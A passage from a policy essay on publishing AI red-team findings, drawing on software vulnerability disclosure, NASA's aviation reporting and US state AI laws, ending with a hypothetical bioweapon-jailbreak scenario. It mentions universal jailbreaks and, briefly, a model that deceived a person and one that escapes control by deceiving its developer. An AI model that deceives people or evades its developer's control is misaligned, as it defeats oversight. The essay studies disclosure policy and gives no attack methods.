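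The deadline matters because the vendor knows that delay will eventually become public. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that disclosing a flaw made a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. In an invented example, a vendor with a 2% chance of patching a secret flaw on any given day would take 50 days on average. Disclosure would raise the chance to nearly 5% and cut the average to a little over 20 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster than minor ones.

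That's probably the best evidence in any field that publicity speeds up repairs to a technical product, but the flaws date from the early 2000s and weren't disclosed at random. Some may have become public because criminals were already using them, which would have hurried the vendor anyway. The comparison is also between public and secret flaws, so it can't separate the effect of naming the vendor from the effect of publishing the other details.

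Project Zero's record suggests that a deadline can get flaws fixed before it expires. According to *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (Schoen, 2022), vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws Project Zero reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Only one flaw that year went past both the deadline and the short grace period Project Zero sometimes grants. There was no comparison group without a deadline, so vendors may have sped up partly because they got better at patching in general.

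Publication also helps attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, found that attacks jumped when a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, probably because the patch told attackers where to look. Many users install patches late, so they remain exposed.

This problem is smaller for a closed AI model than for ordinary software. The developer can update the model for every customer at once, so a tester who publishes after the repair endangers few people. The problem is worse for an open-weight model than for ordinary software, because anyone who wants to misuse the model can keep the old version and use the new attack on it.

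### What if there is no complete fix?

Software testers set deadlines on the assumption that the vendor can fix the fault completely. A programmer can usually correct the faulty code, which stops the attack. An AI developer can block one jailbreak, but UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and it could still find them in OpenAI's after three months of repairs. Testers who waited for a complete fix might therefore never publish, but publishing the attack when the deadline expired could give criminals a working method.

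Testers can get around part of this objection by setting a deadline for publishing the result but keeping the attack secret indefinitely. The joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did roughly this by naming the model and giving its failure rates but withholding the jailbreaks. A tester could also count a fault as fixed once it is hard enough to exploit. For example, it could withhold the developer's name while the developer works towards safeguards that withstand 40 hours of expert attack, then, at the deadline, publish the name and the number of hours the safeguards withstood. Customers would learn how strong the safeguards were, and the developer would have a target it could meet.

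Naming a model as weak still tells criminals which model to try. This was a small risk in May 2024, but by late 2025 protection varied a lot between developers, so a criminal had more to gain from knowing which model was weakest.

In July 2025 Project Zero went further and began a trial in which it announces the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but withholds the technical details (Willis, 2025, *Policy and Disclosure: 2025 Edition*). An AI tester could do the same for a model already on sale. For an unreleased model, it would probably have to wait until launch day to name the developer and the model, since the model's existence may be a commercial secret.

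Neither UK AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a standard deadline for naming developers. UK AISI gave OpenAI only one day's notice of the July 2026 incident. The *Gender Shades* auditors gave companies about two months, which was nearly long enough for IBM to release a new version.

### What confidentiality buys in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly after the controller cleared them to approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew never heard about it.

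The accident helped persuade the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which can't punish them, took over in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA removes anything that would identify the person or the airline, warns the authorities about urgent hazards and adds many of the reports to a public database. In return, the FAA generally won't fine or suspend someone for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

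The scheme has collected more than two million reports. Many describe near misses that no inspector saw, and any airline can learn from them. This makes it much better than United's private warning at spreading a lesson beyond the organisation that made the mistake. The reports usually still give the type of aircraft, so NASA can hide the people involved without hiding a faulty product. But an AI tester can't name a model without identifying its developer.

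But confidentiality serves a different purpose in volunteers' reports than in government tests. A pilot who drifts off course may be the only person who knows, and might keep quiet without protection, so NASA offers confidentiality in exchange for information. When UK AISI finds a jailbreak, it already has the information. All it can gain by offering confidentiality is access to the next model, because the developer then has less to lose from a bad result.

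NASA warns that the reports it collects can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people chose not to report. A tester that asks every model the same questions, by contrast, can measure how often each one fails. Removing the names from a comparison of models therefore loses most of what a customer could use, whereas removing them from a pilot's report loses little information about how common a problem is.

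Aviation's confidential reports also supplement a compulsory system. The FAA still inspects airlines and can ground aircraft, and accident investigators publish reports that name the airline and the manufacturer. The FAA's promise not to punish is valuable because it has the power to punish. UK AISI and CAISI can't fine anyone, so they have no penalty to waive.

A scheme like NASA's could still suit some AI problems, especially near misses that only a developer's own staff see. Illinois has taken a step in this direction. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law the governor signed on 6 July 2026 creates confidential channels for employees to raise AI safety concerns and protects them as whistleblowers. The source of such a report would be harder to hide than in aviation, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few leading AI developers,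 and a detailed account of an unusual incident could point to one of them.

### Compulsory testing and disclosure

A law can remove the need for consent, so the riskiest developers can no longer drop out. But a duty to be tested is different from a duty to publish, and most existing laws impose only part of each duty.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model, summarising their risk assessments and the results. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that such laws generally rely on what developers write about themselves. The Illinois law adds independent verification. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier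 AI* notes that it is the first in the United States to require yearly outside audits of large AI developers.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state's Senate passed, requires audits starting in 2028 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The developer hires the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website.

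An audit like this checks the company's conduct and paperwork. The auditor doesn't have to attack the model, so a developer that promised little in its safety framework and kept its promises could pass with weak safeguards.

The Senate's text also answers the question of names differently for each type of document:

| Document under the Illinois bill | Public? | Developer named? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's report on a new model | Yes, with redactions allowed | Yes |
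| Audit report | Yes, in summary and redacted form | Yes |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Exempt from public records requests | Only to officials |
| Summary of risks from the developer's internal use of models | Exempt from public records requests | Only to officials |
| State's yearly report on incidents | Goes to the legislature and governor | No, anonymized and aggregated |

So even a compulsory system uses anonymized information for the events that would embarrass a developer most. California's yearly incident report will also be anonymized. This is unsurprising because *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the Illinois law as closely tracking California's definitions and structure.

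The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project in July 2026 probably wouldn't have counted, because it caused no known harm and the person the model tried to deceive didn't work for Anthropic.

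#### What Amodei and Congress have proposed

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a stronger federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its five principles include compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. Embedded evaluators could help check whether a fix was real, but the public would benefit directly only if the evaluators were also free to publish what they saw.

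Anthropic's earlier proposals indicate how much it would want made public. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework that would require developers to test their most capable models, engage external evaluators, and disclose results and incidents on an ongoing basis. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* specifies that developers should publish "a summary of the results". Because developers would publish the results themselves, they would be named, but they would also choose the wording. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would also let the government block risky models, and would rate and assign evaluators so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient one. The Illinois bill has no protection against shopping around for an auditor.

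Congress might override the state laws before the first Illinois audit. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a federal power to block unsafe models, a duty of care for AI companies and an end to state AI laws. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". Mowshowitz (2026) quoted that passage with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

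A federal testing regime could also be secret. When the Trump administration finalised its voluntary cyber tests in August 2026, an official gave no details of how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The rules were still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for them under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration that month, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. If the tests became compulsory, the government would have more findings but might not publish any of them.

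### One fault, four systems

Suppose it's 2028, and a government tester finds a universal jailbreak in an American developer's new model three weeks before release. The jailbreak makes the model give detailed help with making a biological weapon. The developer can block this attack in three days but needs 60 days to strengthen the safeguards against others like it.

The table counts days from discovery, so the planned release is on day 21. It assumes that coordinated disclosure has a 90-day deadline and that compulsory disclosure imposes the duties in the Illinois bill.

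| System | Day 0 | Release, day 21 | Afterwards | Who can act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | Developer learns everything | Customers learn nothing unless the developer tells them | Possibly nothing more | Developer |
| Coordinated disclosure | Developer learns everything, including the deadline | Customers still know nothing | Tester names the model on day 90 | Developer at first, then customers, journalists and legislators |
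| Protected report | Neutral body learns of the fault | Other developers may have had a warning without names | Public may read an anonymized account | Developer and its rivals |
| Compulsory disclosure | Developer learns of the fault from the tester | Developer publishes its own summary of risks and test results | Auditor may examine the case, up to a year or so later | Developer, then customers if the summary is clear enough |

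If the tester reports a fault privately, the developer decides how to respond. A careful developer might delay the launch until day 60. Another might block only the reported attack, launch on time, and finish the repair later or not at all. The tester could brief ministers, but ministers would have no legal power to stop the release.

The 90-day deadline gives the developer a reason to finish the repair, since it would want the published result to include it. If the developer launched on time and took the full 60 days, customers would use the weaker safeguards for 39 days without knowing, and would only hear about them 30 days after the repair. A tester could shorten the wait by naming the model and the severity of the fault on launch day while keeping the method secret. A company planning to use the model could then wait or add its own filter. The developer would face much more pressure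 to delay the launch, but criminals would also know which model to search for the fault during those 39 days.

A protected report would help other developers the most, because they could check their own models for the same weakness within days. Neither a private report nor a deadline would normally allow that. Someone would have to write the warning without giving away the attack. The tested developer's identity might not stay secret for long, because rivals would know which company was about to launch a model.

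Compulsory disclosure would make some information public by launch day, but perhaps not much. The developer would have to summarise its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators had been involved. If the government's test wasn't part of the developer's own assessment process, the summary might barely mention it. The developer could redact details to protect public safety, though it would have to describe and justify the redaction. It couldn't legally make a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, so claiming that the safeguards were sound would be legally risky. Since nobody had been hurt, it wouldn't have to report an incident.

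Compulsory testing before release would help less than it might seem to if the tester couldn't stop the launch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate each model but give it no power to block release. If CAISI ran out of time, developers could release on schedule. With only three weeks left, an understaffed tester might not finish confirming the fault.

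Only a power to block releases, like the one in the Senate draft or the one in Anthropic's framework, would let someone other than the developer keep the model off the market on day 21. The government could use that power without publishing its reasons, but it would struggle to keep the developer anonymous because customers would notice that an expected model hadn't arrived.
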